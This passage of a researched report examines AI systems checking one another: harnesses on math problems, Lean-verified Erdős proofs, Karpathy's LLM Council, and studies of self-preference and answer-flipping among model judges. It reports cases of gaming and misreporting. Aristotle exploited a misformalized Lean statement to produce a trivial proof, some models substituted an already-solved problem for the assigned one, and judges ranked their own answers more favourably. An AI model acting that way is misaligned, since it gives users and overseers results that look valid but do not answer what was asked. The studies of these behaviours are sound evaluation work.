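One of the four systems was GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine the results. Two harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and one of them also used Gemini and Claude. The organizers concluded that a harness can produce better mathematics than its underlying model but costs much more. The two that relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $3,200 and $4,800 to run, compared with $117 for the model alone.

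This is closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the first round, because the underlying model was largely the same. But the harnesses also used far more computation. A fairer test of whether the exchange helped would be to spend the same few thousand dollars on separate attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro and then choose among them.

The referees also found errors that the harnesses' own checks had missed. On a probability problem, one harness based its proof on a lemma that didn't appear in the published works it cited, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the lemma. They also complained that solutions covered routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing "standard arguments". This makes a faulty proof look thorough, which can mislead a model asked for its opinion as easily as a person.

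### Erdős problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. A website collects them, and volunteers discuss them. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, worked on problem 728 by passing an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic.

The Aristotle system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which statements and their proofs are both code. Lean's proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved, regardless of how convincing the argument sounds. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system worked on a few chapters of a textbook that Terence Tao wrote in Lean and produced explicit counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written.

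Problem 728 asks how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Read literally, the problem is trivial, because if *n* equals *a*, the two products are identical and the gap is *b*, which can be as large as anyone likes. The result eventually proved avoids such cases by keeping *a* and *b* smaller than *n* by a fixed proportion. Under that restriction, for any two positive constants *C*₁ < *C*₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

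Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records how the proof moved between people and programs:

| Date | Step | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Barreto announces a Lean proof that Aristotle produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro | Lean checked the steps |
| After January 4 | Forum members decide that the problem's wording was vague and count the proof as a partial result | People judged the statement |
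| January 5 | Barreto asks GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument extends to the version the forum has settled on, and it says yes | Only the model's opinion |
| January 6 | Aristotle turns the new response into a second Lean proof | Lean checked the steps |
| January 6 | Boris Alexeev runs Aristotle again to simplify the proof | Lean checked the steps |
| Afterward | A forum member looks for an earlier solution and finds none | A person searched the literature |
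| Later in January | Sothanaphan and ChatGPT turn the Lean proof into ordinary mathematical prose | Sothanaphan checked the text by hand |

The first Lean proof was valid, but it proved a version of the problem that people later decided wasn't the intended one. On January 5, Barreto had only a model's claim that its argument could be extended, much as in an ordinary exchange between chat windows. The Lean proof the next day made it unnecessary to rely on that claim.

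Lean checks whether the steps of a proof are valid, not who thought of them, so it couldn't show whether a human had contributed an idea to the second proof. At one point, forum members believed that the proof had used a human's mathematical observation. Barreto said it hadn't, and Tao supported the view that the AI systems had solved the problem on their own.

Tao wrote on the social network Mathstodon that the solution was "more or less autonomous", after some feedback on an initial attempt. He added that people had found similar results with similar proofs, and that the flawed wording helped explain why nobody had published a solution before. The mathematician Carl Pomerance then showed that extending his own earlier work gave much the same result.

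### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A critic that reads an ordinary proof can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote it, such as accepting a false lemma or objecting to a sound one. Lean rejects invalid steps, however persuasive the argument, so a person who receives a complete Lean proof doesn't need to trust either of the models that produced it. They still need to confirm that the Lean statement matches what they meant.

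According to a post by the mathematical physicist John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in how someone had written the problem in Lean. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reposts Tao's account of a more careful case, problem 367. Gemini Deep Think proved a key identity in about ten minutes, and Tao spent half an hour making the proof more elementary by hand. Alexeev then used Aristotle to write the Lean version, but wrote the final statement himself "to guard against AI exploits". *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system with a similar precaution. It receives a research paper and a separate file of the statements it has to prove.

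A reader without Lean faces the same difficulty. In the organizers' test of the first batch, models sometimes replaced problem 3 with a related one that someone had already solved. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI proof checkers against the First Proof referees' reports. Because of such substitutions, it has a model confirm that the proof addresses the assigned problem before the main check, but that confirmation is also a model's opinion.

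A Lean proof can be correct even when the draft it came from is wrong. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that its authors gave Aristotle a proof drafted by ChatGPT. One step needed a rule that never sends two different inputs to the same output, but ChatGPT's rule could send different inputs to the same output. Aristotle replaced it with a rule that worked and completed the proof. The authors noticed the gap in the draft only afterward and were puzzled that a faulty argument had passed. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to see what had changed.

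In this report's terms, that was a correction, and probably a more reliable one than any written critique could have been. But nobody had told the authors about the mistake. If they had published ChatGPT's version with a note that Lean had verified the result, they would have printed a wrong proof of a true theorem.

### A loop of provers and verifiers

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, combine model critique with a formal check. Two copies of GPT-5, a prover and a verifier, work in a loop. The prover writes a proof. The verifier either accepts it or explains where and why it fails, and the prover tries again using that explanation. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a proof or the prover reaches a limit on attempts.

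An accepted proof then goes through two more checks. The prover rewrites it in Lean, and a person compares the assumptions and conclusion of the Lean version with those of the original theorem. If they match, Lean checks the steps in between. The person has to understand what the proof claims to prove, but doesn't have to follow the proof itself, which may be long and difficult. Le Duc and Liberti note that this procedure certifies the Lean proof and not the prose version, because of the same problem that the users of Aristotle ran into.

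The researchers report that the method solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and nearly a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But the paper opens with a warning that none of its proofs should yet be taken as correct. The Lean stage, which people partly carried out, was taking much longer than expected, and the researchers had asked human experts to check the proofs. So the results mostly reflect how many proofs written by one copy of GPT-5 were accepted by another. They can't show how often the verifier was right, which would require counting the accepted proofs that later failed and the valid ones it rejected.

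Lean versions have since become much easier to produce. In May 2026, Physics World reported, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A Lean version now accompanies the informal argument, and readers can list its axioms with a single command to confirm that it contains no hidden assumptions. As of late 2026, the most prominent AI proofs generally come with a Lean version. Specialists also examine these proofs, including by confirming that the theorem is the intended one, explaining the argument and checking whether it properly credits earlier research.

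### What the go-between contributed

The people in both cases did much more than copy and paste. At OpenAI, they decided which strategies to retry, brought in expert feedback and selected which attempts to publish. Barreto paired ChatGPT with a system whose output Lean could check, and gave ChatGPT a better version of the question once the forum had worked out what it should be. If he hadn't gone back to ChatGPT, problem 728 would have remained only partly solved, however well the two systems worked together.

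Selection alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If experts can recognize the valid proof, the success rate more than doubles without any model reading another's work. OpenAI's model was also improving throughout the week, so a later attempt might have succeeded regardless of what ChatGPT had said about an earlier one.

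OpenAI published examples of prompts that simulate its staff's exchanges with the models. The examples don't show how many errors ChatGPT found, how many of its objections were mistaken, or whether the internal model ever abandoned a valid proof because of a mistaken objection. To measure ChatGPT's contribution, the staff would have needed to ask the internal model to recheck half of the drafts without ChatGPT's critiques.

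The record for problem 728 is more complete, but it describes one success. People who try the same thing and fail rarely write it up, and failures are probably far more common. *LeanMarathon* cites a much larger search by Google DeepMind, in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". Nobody reports giving Aristotle the clarified problem without ChatGPT's argument. Lean established that the final proof was valid, but that doesn't show whether Aristotle needed the argument to find it.

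## Assistants that rank one another's answers without names

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a small program called LLM Council that automates the work of the human go-between. In describing it, Karpathy suggested putting a question to a group of models instead of one favorite, and named GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 as possible members. Language Log reproduced the description the next day in a post titled *LLM Council*.

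### Nine calls for one question

The program works in three stages:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. The program labels the answers Response A, Response B and so on, and sends the full set to every model. Each model comments on the strengths and weaknesses of every answer, including its own, and ranks them from best to worst.
3. A "chairman" model reads the question, the answers and the reviews, and writes the final answer. VentureBeat reported that Karpathy had given this job to Gemini 3.

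With four models, the process takes nine calls: four for the answers, four for the reviews and one for the final answer. Each review happens in a fresh conversation, so the model's earlier answer doesn't appear under the assistant role. A person doing this by hand would have to open new chats to get the same effect.

No model revises its own answer. A right answer can still get lost, but only if the chairman drops it.

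The names are hidden only during the ranking. The chairman's prompt shows each answer under the name of the model that wrote it, including the chairman's own answer if it is also a member. The program also doesn't shuffle the answers, so unless a call fails, Response A comes from the same model every time, and every reviewer reads the answers in the same order. Reitich's experiment with reordered candidates gives some reason to worry about this, because a reviewer that tends to prefer the first answer would keep favoring the same model.

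Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released Model Council, a product built on the same idea, in February 2026. The similarly named Language Model Council, an academic study from 2025, had models collectively produce and judge test material to compare models on highly subjective tasks, whereas Karpathy's program is meant to answer a user's question.

### Picking a rival's answer

Karpathy tried the program while reading book chapters and wrote that the models were often "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". According to VentureBeat, the models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and put Claude last. Karpathy didn't entirely agree. He found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred a more condensed answer.

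The observation can still be consistent with research on self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own text when judging. An unbiased reviewer of four equally good answers would rank its own first only a quarter of the time. A reviewer that ranked its own first half the time would be strongly biased, but it would still rank a rival first the other half of the time.

A simple win rate also can't distinguish a model that favors itself from one that writes better answers, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. And a model may favor itself even when it ranks rivals higher. If three reviewers put Claude's answer fourth and Claude puts it third, Claude has ranked two rivals above itself but still ranked its own answer higher than the other reviewers did.

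Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured that kind of difference. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names hidden and the order randomized for each judge and question. For every answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

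Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means the author ranked the answer more favorably than the other judges did. Every judge ranks the same text, so a model doesn't get a higher result simply by writing well.

The average was 1.22 places out of eight, and all eight models favored their own answers, including those whose answers were among the weakest. So Karpathy's models could have been just as biased and still produced the rankings that surprised him.

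### What removing names can prevent

Ansari and colleagues also repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with each answer's author named. Self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places, so hiding the names had not reduced it on these questions.

Hiding authorship mattered much more in an experiment where models selected sentences instead of writing them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting for a story. Each model repeatedly chose the 20 sentences it found most useful, and all ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Since the models wrote nothing new, a judge couldn't recognize its own phrasing. A simple statistical classifier could still identify the source model about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

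Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining difference in the average score was 0.003 points.

The researchers then labeled each selection as "your own" or from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, and who had really made them made almost no difference. With the "own" label, selections averaged 4.92 when the judge had made them and 4.91 when it hadn't. With the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

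Removing names therefore protects a ranking against a judge that favors whatever it takes to be its own. It may help less when the label is a product name, as in Ansari and colleagues' test, perhaps because a model doesn't always connect the name with itself. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also differed in the task and in whether the judge scored items one at a time or ranked them together.

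Any self-preference that remains after the names are removed has to come from the text, possibly from its style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess whether they had written each output, and found that they favored their own outputs more when they recognized them, especially on programming problems. It also tested whether judges simply prefer text they find predictable. Some self-preference remained even among the most predictable outputs, so predictability doesn't fully explain it.

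A model may also approve of its own answer because it relies on the same beliefs when it reviews as when it answers. If it wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug in its answer and then approve of that recommendation in its review. This would raise Ansari and colleagues' measure even if the model didn't recognize the answer, just as a preference for answers it recognizes as its own would. Rewriting every answer in the same neutral style might hide the author, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

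In a council, some of the bias cancels out. If each of four models moves its own answer up one place, every answer gains a place from its author and loses about as much from the other reviewers. Unequal biases don't fully cancel, and Ansari and colleagues found that the size of the bias varied substantially between judges. Even so, if only one member of a four-model council moved its answer up a place, that answer's average rank would improve by just a quarter of a place. A relay who asks a single assistant to choose between its own answer and a rival's has no other reviewers to offset the bias.

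### Where a better answer could come from

A council's final answer can be better than a single model's for at least three reasons. The council has several answers to choose from, the reviews may identify the good ones, and the model that writes the final answer might have done well on its own.

Separating the effects of the members' answers, the reviews and the final writer takes several comparisons. If the council doesn't beat its best member, the user could have asked that model alone. The reviews deserve credit only if the council also beats a majority vote or a plain merger of the same answers. The final writer's unaided answer shows how much that model contributed by itself. Evaluations of councils usually include only some of these comparisons.

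### One hundred eye cases

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's code and tested it on 100 written cases for which ophthalmologists had specified the diagnoses. They formed three councils of four models each: one of expensive flagship models, one of faster and cheaper models, and one of open-source models. Each council's chairman was its highest-ranked member on a public leaderboard. The chairman also received the answers without names, unlike in Karpathy's original.

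Claude Opus 4.6, which wasn't in any council, compared the answers with the specialists' notes. It judged whether the main diagnosis was right and whether following the advice could harm a patient.

| Council | Correct: council | Correct: average member | Correct: best member | Harmful: council | Harmful: average member | Harmful: safest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 95% | 90.8% | 95% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 10% | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
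| Fast | 96% | 86.5% | 95% (GPT-5.2) | 16% | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open-source | 91% | 83.2% | 92% (Kimi K2) | 22% | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) |

The paper's main results compare each council with its average member, and all three councils did clearly better. But each council was barely more accurate than its best member. The gain was slightly larger with a second judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored each council one or two points above its most accurate member.

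The flagship council and Gemini 3 Pro each got 95 cases right. The council corrected four of Gemini's five wrong diagnoses (80%) but missed four of the 95 cases Gemini got right (4%), so the gains and losses cancelled out. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the fast models, got 27 cases wrong. Its council got 24 of those right and missed one case that Haiku got right.

Two of the councils were less safe than their safest member. GPT-5.2 gave potentially harmful advice in 9 cases, and its council did so in 16. In eight cases the council's advice was harmful where GPT-5.2's had been safe, and the reverse happened once. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have diluted a strong answer. The open-source council, which had no comparably safe member, was safer than all four of its models.

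The councils were better at removing bad advice than at supplying what was missing. Of the harmful council answers, 60.4% were harmful only because they left something out, compared with 44.5% for single models. Councils gave fewer harmful answers overall, so the share of all answers with this fault still fell, from about 14% to 10%. The share that recommended something harmful fell from about 17% to 6%. Misaghi and colleagues think useful points made by only one model may be lost in the search for consensus.

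These results can't show how much each of the three sources contributed to the gain, because the study didn't test a majority vote, a merger without reviews or a second chairman for the same council. The benefit is clearer for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since using a council avoids the risk of picking Claude Haiku 4.5. But someone who knew that GPT-5.2 was the strongest fast model would have received safer advice from it alone, with one call instead of nine.

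The harm figures also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 found potential harm in 10% of the flagship council's answers, and o4-mini found it in 19%. Both judges still rated the councils as safer than their average members.

### A gain that changed sign

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, include both a council without mutual ranking, called Standard Council, and a plain merger. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answer a research question. In Standard Council, Grok 4.6 lists the claims, agreements, conflicts and sources in the three answers, and a separate call to Grok 4.6 writes the final answer from those notes without seeing the originals. In the plain merger, one call to Grok 4.6 reads the same three answers and writes the final one directly.

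The researchers used 100 questions from a benchmark called DRACO, which comes with a list of scoring criteria for each question. No model could search the web. DeepSeek Flash scored the answers:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard Council | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 |
| Plain merger by Grok 4.6 | 69.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 64.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 62.65 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

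The council beat the merger by 1.87 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 3.48. This figure differs slightly from the table because it comes from unrounded scores. On 68 of the 100 questions, however, the council lost to the merger by 1.69 points.

The 68 questions are the ones on which both methods apparently used the same version of Grok. Every reply from the model's provider carries a label identifying the model that produced it. The researchers always requested "grok-4.6". All the council's answers came back labeled "grok-4.6-build", but the merger, which they ran three days later, returned that label on only 68 questions and "grok-4.6" on the other 32. The results for those 32 follow from the published figures by subtraction:

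| Label on the merged answer | Questions | Council minus merger | Council's wins, ties and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the council's | 68 | −1.69 | 20, 5, 43 |
| Different | 32 | about +9.4 | 29, 0, 3 |
| All | 100 | +1.87 | 49, 5, 46 |

So the overall gain comes entirely from the 32 questions on which the labels differed. If the other label meant a weaker writer, the council came out ahead on those questions because the merger happened to get that writer. That would explain the change of sign, but it isn't certain. Wu and colleagues note that the labels don't show whether the underlying model changed, and they divided the questions only after the experiment. The 32 questions might also have been unusual in some other way.

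The 68 matching questions are better evidence about the analyst because the writer's skill is more nearly equal there. On those questions, there is no sign that the extra step improved the score, even though the council's two calls produced about three times as much text as the merger's one. A proper test would run both methods again on all 100 questions with a fixed version of Grok.

Having several answers to draw on made a far larger difference. Grok scored almost 19 points more with three answers than it did alone, but most of that gain only brought it up to Claude's level. The council scored 0.47 points more than Claude, and each scored higher than the other on 49 questions. Even picking the highest-scoring of the three original answers every time would have given an average of only 72.35, less than two points above always choosing Claude's.

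Wu and colleagues didn't try a different writer, so nobody knows whether Claude would have made more of the same material than Grok did.

### Details that only one model supplied

Combining answers could do better than picking one when each answer contained different useful information. One DRACO question was about the structural-steel market in New Zealand. GPT supplied a table of employment figures, and Claude suggested ways to estimate production where official statistics were missing. The analyst kept both and warned that the employment figures were not official. The final answer scored 88.1, compared with 81.7 for the best of the three originals.

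On a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, the council scored lower than all three. The analyst had excluded any ranking of insurers that didn't compare the wording of their policies. This was arguably responsible, but the scoring criteria rewarded a ranking. The analyst's notes record the decision, which makes the process easier to check even when it doesn't raise the score.

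Across all the questions, the final answer covered 99.1% of the points that all three models had made adequately, but just 51.1% of those that only one model had made. The plain merger covered 43.7% of the single-model points, although the differing versions of Grok affect this comparison too.

Krishnan (2026), in *LLM councils show groupthink*, looked for the same kind of loss on 16 open-ended strategy and writing prompts. He divided the models' answers into separate ideas, had two model judges rate them with their sources hidden, and checked which of the best ideas each of three methods kept. A plain merger kept 22% of the good ideas that only one model had proposed, a council with peer review kept 24%, and choosing one whole answer kept 37%.

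The peer reviews did seem to help good ideas that several models had proposed, and about a third of those survived. One of the lost ideas was a plan to repair damaged customer records by asking users to confirm their details at the next login. With 16 prompts and few shared ideas, the exact percentages don't mean much. But anyone who wants unusual ideas should probably read the original answers, which Karpathy's program returns along with the final one.

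### Peer review compared with a vote

A test with no chairman gives the clearest evidence for the reviews themselves. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had five small models answer 2,017 medical questions from three collections, showing their reasoning. The models then scored every answer from 0 to 5, including their own, and the answer with the highest combined score won. No one wrote a new final answer, so any gain couldn't come from a chairman's writing skill. The study compared this method with a majority vote over the same answers.

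The best combination of models (DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and GPT-oss-20B) averaged 82.0% with peer review and 76.1% with a vote. GPT-oss-20B alone averaged 77.7%, so roughly a quarter of peer review's gain over voting could have come from always using GPT-oss-20B's answer. The remaining 4.3 points required using the review scores to choose different models' answers on different questions.

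Voting is a weak baseline for this group because DeepSeek's vote counts as much as GPT-oss-20B's, even though DeepSeek was right only 43.7% of the time. In peer review, reviewers can give DeepSeek's answers low scores. Zhan and colleagues also chose their best combination by its results on the test questions, which makes it look slightly better than it is. But all 15 groups that included GPT-oss-20B did better with peer review than GPT-oss-20B did alone.

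The results were less encouraging for groups without GPT-oss-20B. Four such groups scored between 72.8% and 76.1%, all below the 76.2% that Phi-4, a member of each, scored alone. For Qwen, Llama and Phi-4, voting scored slightly higher than peer review, at 74.3% against 73.7%. Peer review seems to need at least one capable participant, though the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-oss-20B mattered more for its answers or for its scores.

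To test whether self-preference was distorting the choice, Zhan and colleagues also stopped models from scoring their own answers. The best combination went from 82.0% to 82.1%, but 13 of the 15 groups in this test did slightly worse, by about three points at most. One possible reason is that when a strong model favors its own answer, that answer is usually right. Another is that each answer had one fewer reviewer.

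In this method each model reviews each answer in a separate call, so five models need 30 calls (5 for answers and 25 for reviews), compared with five for a vote. Karpathy's program saves calls by putting all the answers into one review prompt. Zhan and colleagues didn't test what using all 30 calls for answers would have achieved, or whether GPT-oss-20B could have chosen as well by reviewing the answers alone.

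## Whether a model keeps a right answer when another model objects

Karpathy's council never sends reviews back to the models that wrote the answers, but a person relaying critiques by hand usually does. The first assistant then has to decide whether to stand by its answer. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often models give up right answers at that point, and their results appear at first to conflict. In one, seven models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. In the other, most of the ten models gave up few or no right answers after replies from real peers, and the replies also corrected many wrong answers.

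### Arguments for the wrong answer

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard 57-subject exam for language models. They first gave a model a question and told it to defend one of the wrong options. It had to write exactly one, three, five or ten sentences, make the strongest case it could, attack every other option and avoid hedges such as "however" and "although". It could refuse.

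They then opened a fresh chat and asked a model the same question in the usual way. If it chose the right option, they showed it the prepared argument, described only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning".

The table gives the flip rates. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four argument lengths, and both show how the model responded to arguments it had written itself. The last column covers ten-sentence arguments by the other six models.

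| Challenged model | Anonymous argument | Same argument, labeled as the model's own | Other models' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 13.6% |

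Within the Qwen family, larger models changed their answers less often. This pattern did not hold across families, since Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Longer arguments made little difference on average (48.4% for one sentence, 50.2% for ten), but they changed the rates for the two smaller Qwen models by about ten points.

The label in the third column was a single line stating that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session. Adding it raised every model's flip rate, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models tend to stay consistent with reasoning presented as their own. The line was true but omitted that the model had been instructed to write the reasoning. A go-between who gets a critique from a second chat with the same assistant and brings it back with "you said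 this yourself" may be applying the same pressure.

### Who is challenged and who argues

Nikeghbal and colleagues also compared flip rates across every combination of challenged model, arguing model and subject. The challenged model explained 76.7% of the variance, the arguing model 12.0% and the subject 9.3%. The challenged model's share is large partly because the seven models differed so much in stability. It would explain much less in a comparison limited to the three most stable models.

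Every critic in this experiment was instructed to defend a wrong answer, so the 12.0% reflects only how persuasive each model is when it is wrong. In an ordinary exchange, a good critic mostly objects to answers that contain real errors. The experiment doesn't test that skill, so it doesn't show that the choice of critic hardly matters.

The models that wrote the most persuasive arguments were also among the hardest to persuade. For each question, the researchers picked the one argument that had flipped the most models, and GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these, more than any other model. The selected arguments raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 45.8% to 69.4%. Some of the increase is automatic, because the researchers chose arguments that had succeeded against the same seven models. Still, a go-between who passes on only the most convincing of several assistants'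 critiques is making a similar selection, and if the original answer was right, that critique is the one most likely to make the assistant abandon it.

A model's willingness to argue for a wrong answer was a poor predictor of whether it would keep a right answer when another model objected. Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3% of the requests to write such an argument, the highest rate of the seven models, while GPT-5.1 refused 0.1%. Yet Llama-3.1-8B gave in to nearly every argument it was shown.

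### Three real peers or three invented ones

The second experiment comes from GRIP, a benchmark by Jawaid and colleagues that pairs computer-drawn pictures with questions, such as whether a stack of blocks will tip over. The program that draws each picture also calculates the answer, so no person has to judge which answer is right.

In the cross-examination part, ten models answered an open-ended question about each of 2,000 images and justified their answers in two to four sentences. Each model then saw its own reply again, followed by three replies from real peers, three invented replies or, in the control, only a request for a final answer.

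The three invented peers all gave the same answer with the same justification, word for word, and always contradicted the model. They gave a plausible wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong. The real peers had simply answered the question, so they could agree with the model or disagree with one another.

The table shows how often each model abandoned a right answer in the control and how many percentage points the peers added to that rate. An asterisk marks a figure that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

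| Model | Capitulation in the control | Added capitulation, real peers | Added correction, real peers | Added capitulation, invented peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.6% | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8% | −0.2* | 23.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 6.0 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.3% | 2.6 | 10.8 | 16.4 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 8.0% | −1.6* | 12.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.7% | 1.2* | 20.5 | 38.6 |
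| Inkling | 2.0% | 3.8* | 26.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.8% | 9.0 | 27.5 | 46.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 10.0% | 3.9* | 34.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.0% | 14.8 | 32.7 | 61.3 |

Real peers raised the correction rate in all ten models, by 8.70 to 34.87 points. Their effect on capitulation was indistinguishable from zero for five models and exceeded ten points only for GPT-5.6 Luna. The 95% confidence interval for Perplexity Sonar Pro, one of those five, runs from −1.6 to 9.1 points, so real peers might still have led it to abandon as many as one in eleven of its right answers.

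Every model capitulated more often to invented peers than to real ones, though the difference was not clear for Gemini. When the invented peers had the right answer, they also raised corrections by 72 to 95 points. Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 97% of its wrong answers in that condition but also abandoned 48% of its right ones, as one would expect from a model that largely goes along with unanimous peers.

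Hao and colleagues saw something similar when they gave GPT-4o four peer answers and varied how many were right. GPT-4o answered correctly 5.6% of the time when no peer answer was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One right answer against three wrong ones barely helped, so the number of peers on each side seems to have mattered a lot.

Real peers can also all agree on a wrong answer. On one pathfinding question in an earlier part of GRIP, only GPT-5.6 Sol was right, and six of the other nine models gave the same wrong answer. If a relay had picked three of those nine at random and shown their answers to GPT-5.6 Sol, all three would have given that wrong answer in 20 of the 84 possible combinations, about a quarter of the time.

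### Changes that happen anyway

GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.59% of its right answers after reading real peers' responses. It abandoned 12.79% in the control, where the researchers showed it no peer responses and just asked for its final answer, so there is no sign that the peers did any harm.

Adjusting for the control also reverses which model looks more easily misled. After reading responses from real peers, Claude Opus 5 abandoned 5.98% of its right answers, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. But Claude abandoned none in the control, so the whole 5.98% counts as an effect of the peers, and its adjusted rate is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

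Some models change their answers far more often than others when asked to reconsider alone, so no single correction for this would work for every model. On disputed questions, Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a second kind of control, showing models their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. This helps separate the effect of what the peers wrote from the effect of a longer prompt.

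*Who Flips?* has no control of this kind. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its replies, but this doesn't make up for the missing control. In Hao and colleagues' study, the copies of GPT-4o often changed their answers when reconsidering alone, even at temperature 0.

The missing control matters most for the stable models. If Qwen3.5-35B abandoned right answers as readily as GPT-5.6 Sol does when simply asked again, the arguments would account for less than five points of its 17.5%. No plausible control could explain away Llama-3.1-8B's 97.3%, but the wording of the question might explain some of it, because "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?" rather suggests that the answer has changed. The self-attribution result is more reliable because it compares the same arguments with and without one line, so any tendency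 to change when asked again affects both conditions.

### One model's score before and after

The accuracy formula from the first section needs the unadjusted rates, because an answer that would have changed anyway still counts in the final score. The counts and rates in GRIP's control condition imply that GPT-5.6 Sol initially got 258 of 667 questions right, or 38.7%. With real peers it abandoned 12.59% of its right answers and corrected 28.12% of its wrong ones:

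accuracy after = 0.387 × (1 − 0.126) + 0.613 × 0.281 ≈ 0.51

So its accuracy rose from about 39% to about 51%. In the control, where it was simply asked again, it corrected only 4.65% of its wrong answers, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of just under 37%. Accuracy after reading the peers was therefore roughly 14 points higher than after being asked again, and 12 points higher than if it had kept its first answer.

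GPT-5.6 Sol gained this much because it started with so many wrong answers to correct. At the same two rates, the exchange would stop helping once its starting accuracy passed 69%. The rates would probably differ on easier questions, so the 69% figure is only a rough guide.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model, got about 60% right at first, judging by its control figures. With real peers, it abandoned 8.36% of its right answers and corrected 12.56% of its wrong ones, which left its score at about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol's improved score was still well below that, so a relay who knew which model was better could have kept Gemini's first answer, as in Reitich's arithmetic experiment.

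### A user who insists on the wrong answer

GRIP also tests challenges from the user. The researchers replayed a stored answer and followed it with "Actually the answer is X", the same claim with a reason, or a vaguer "Are you sure about that? I think it might be different." X was wrong when the stored answer was right, and correct otherwise. Another control asked only for a final answer.

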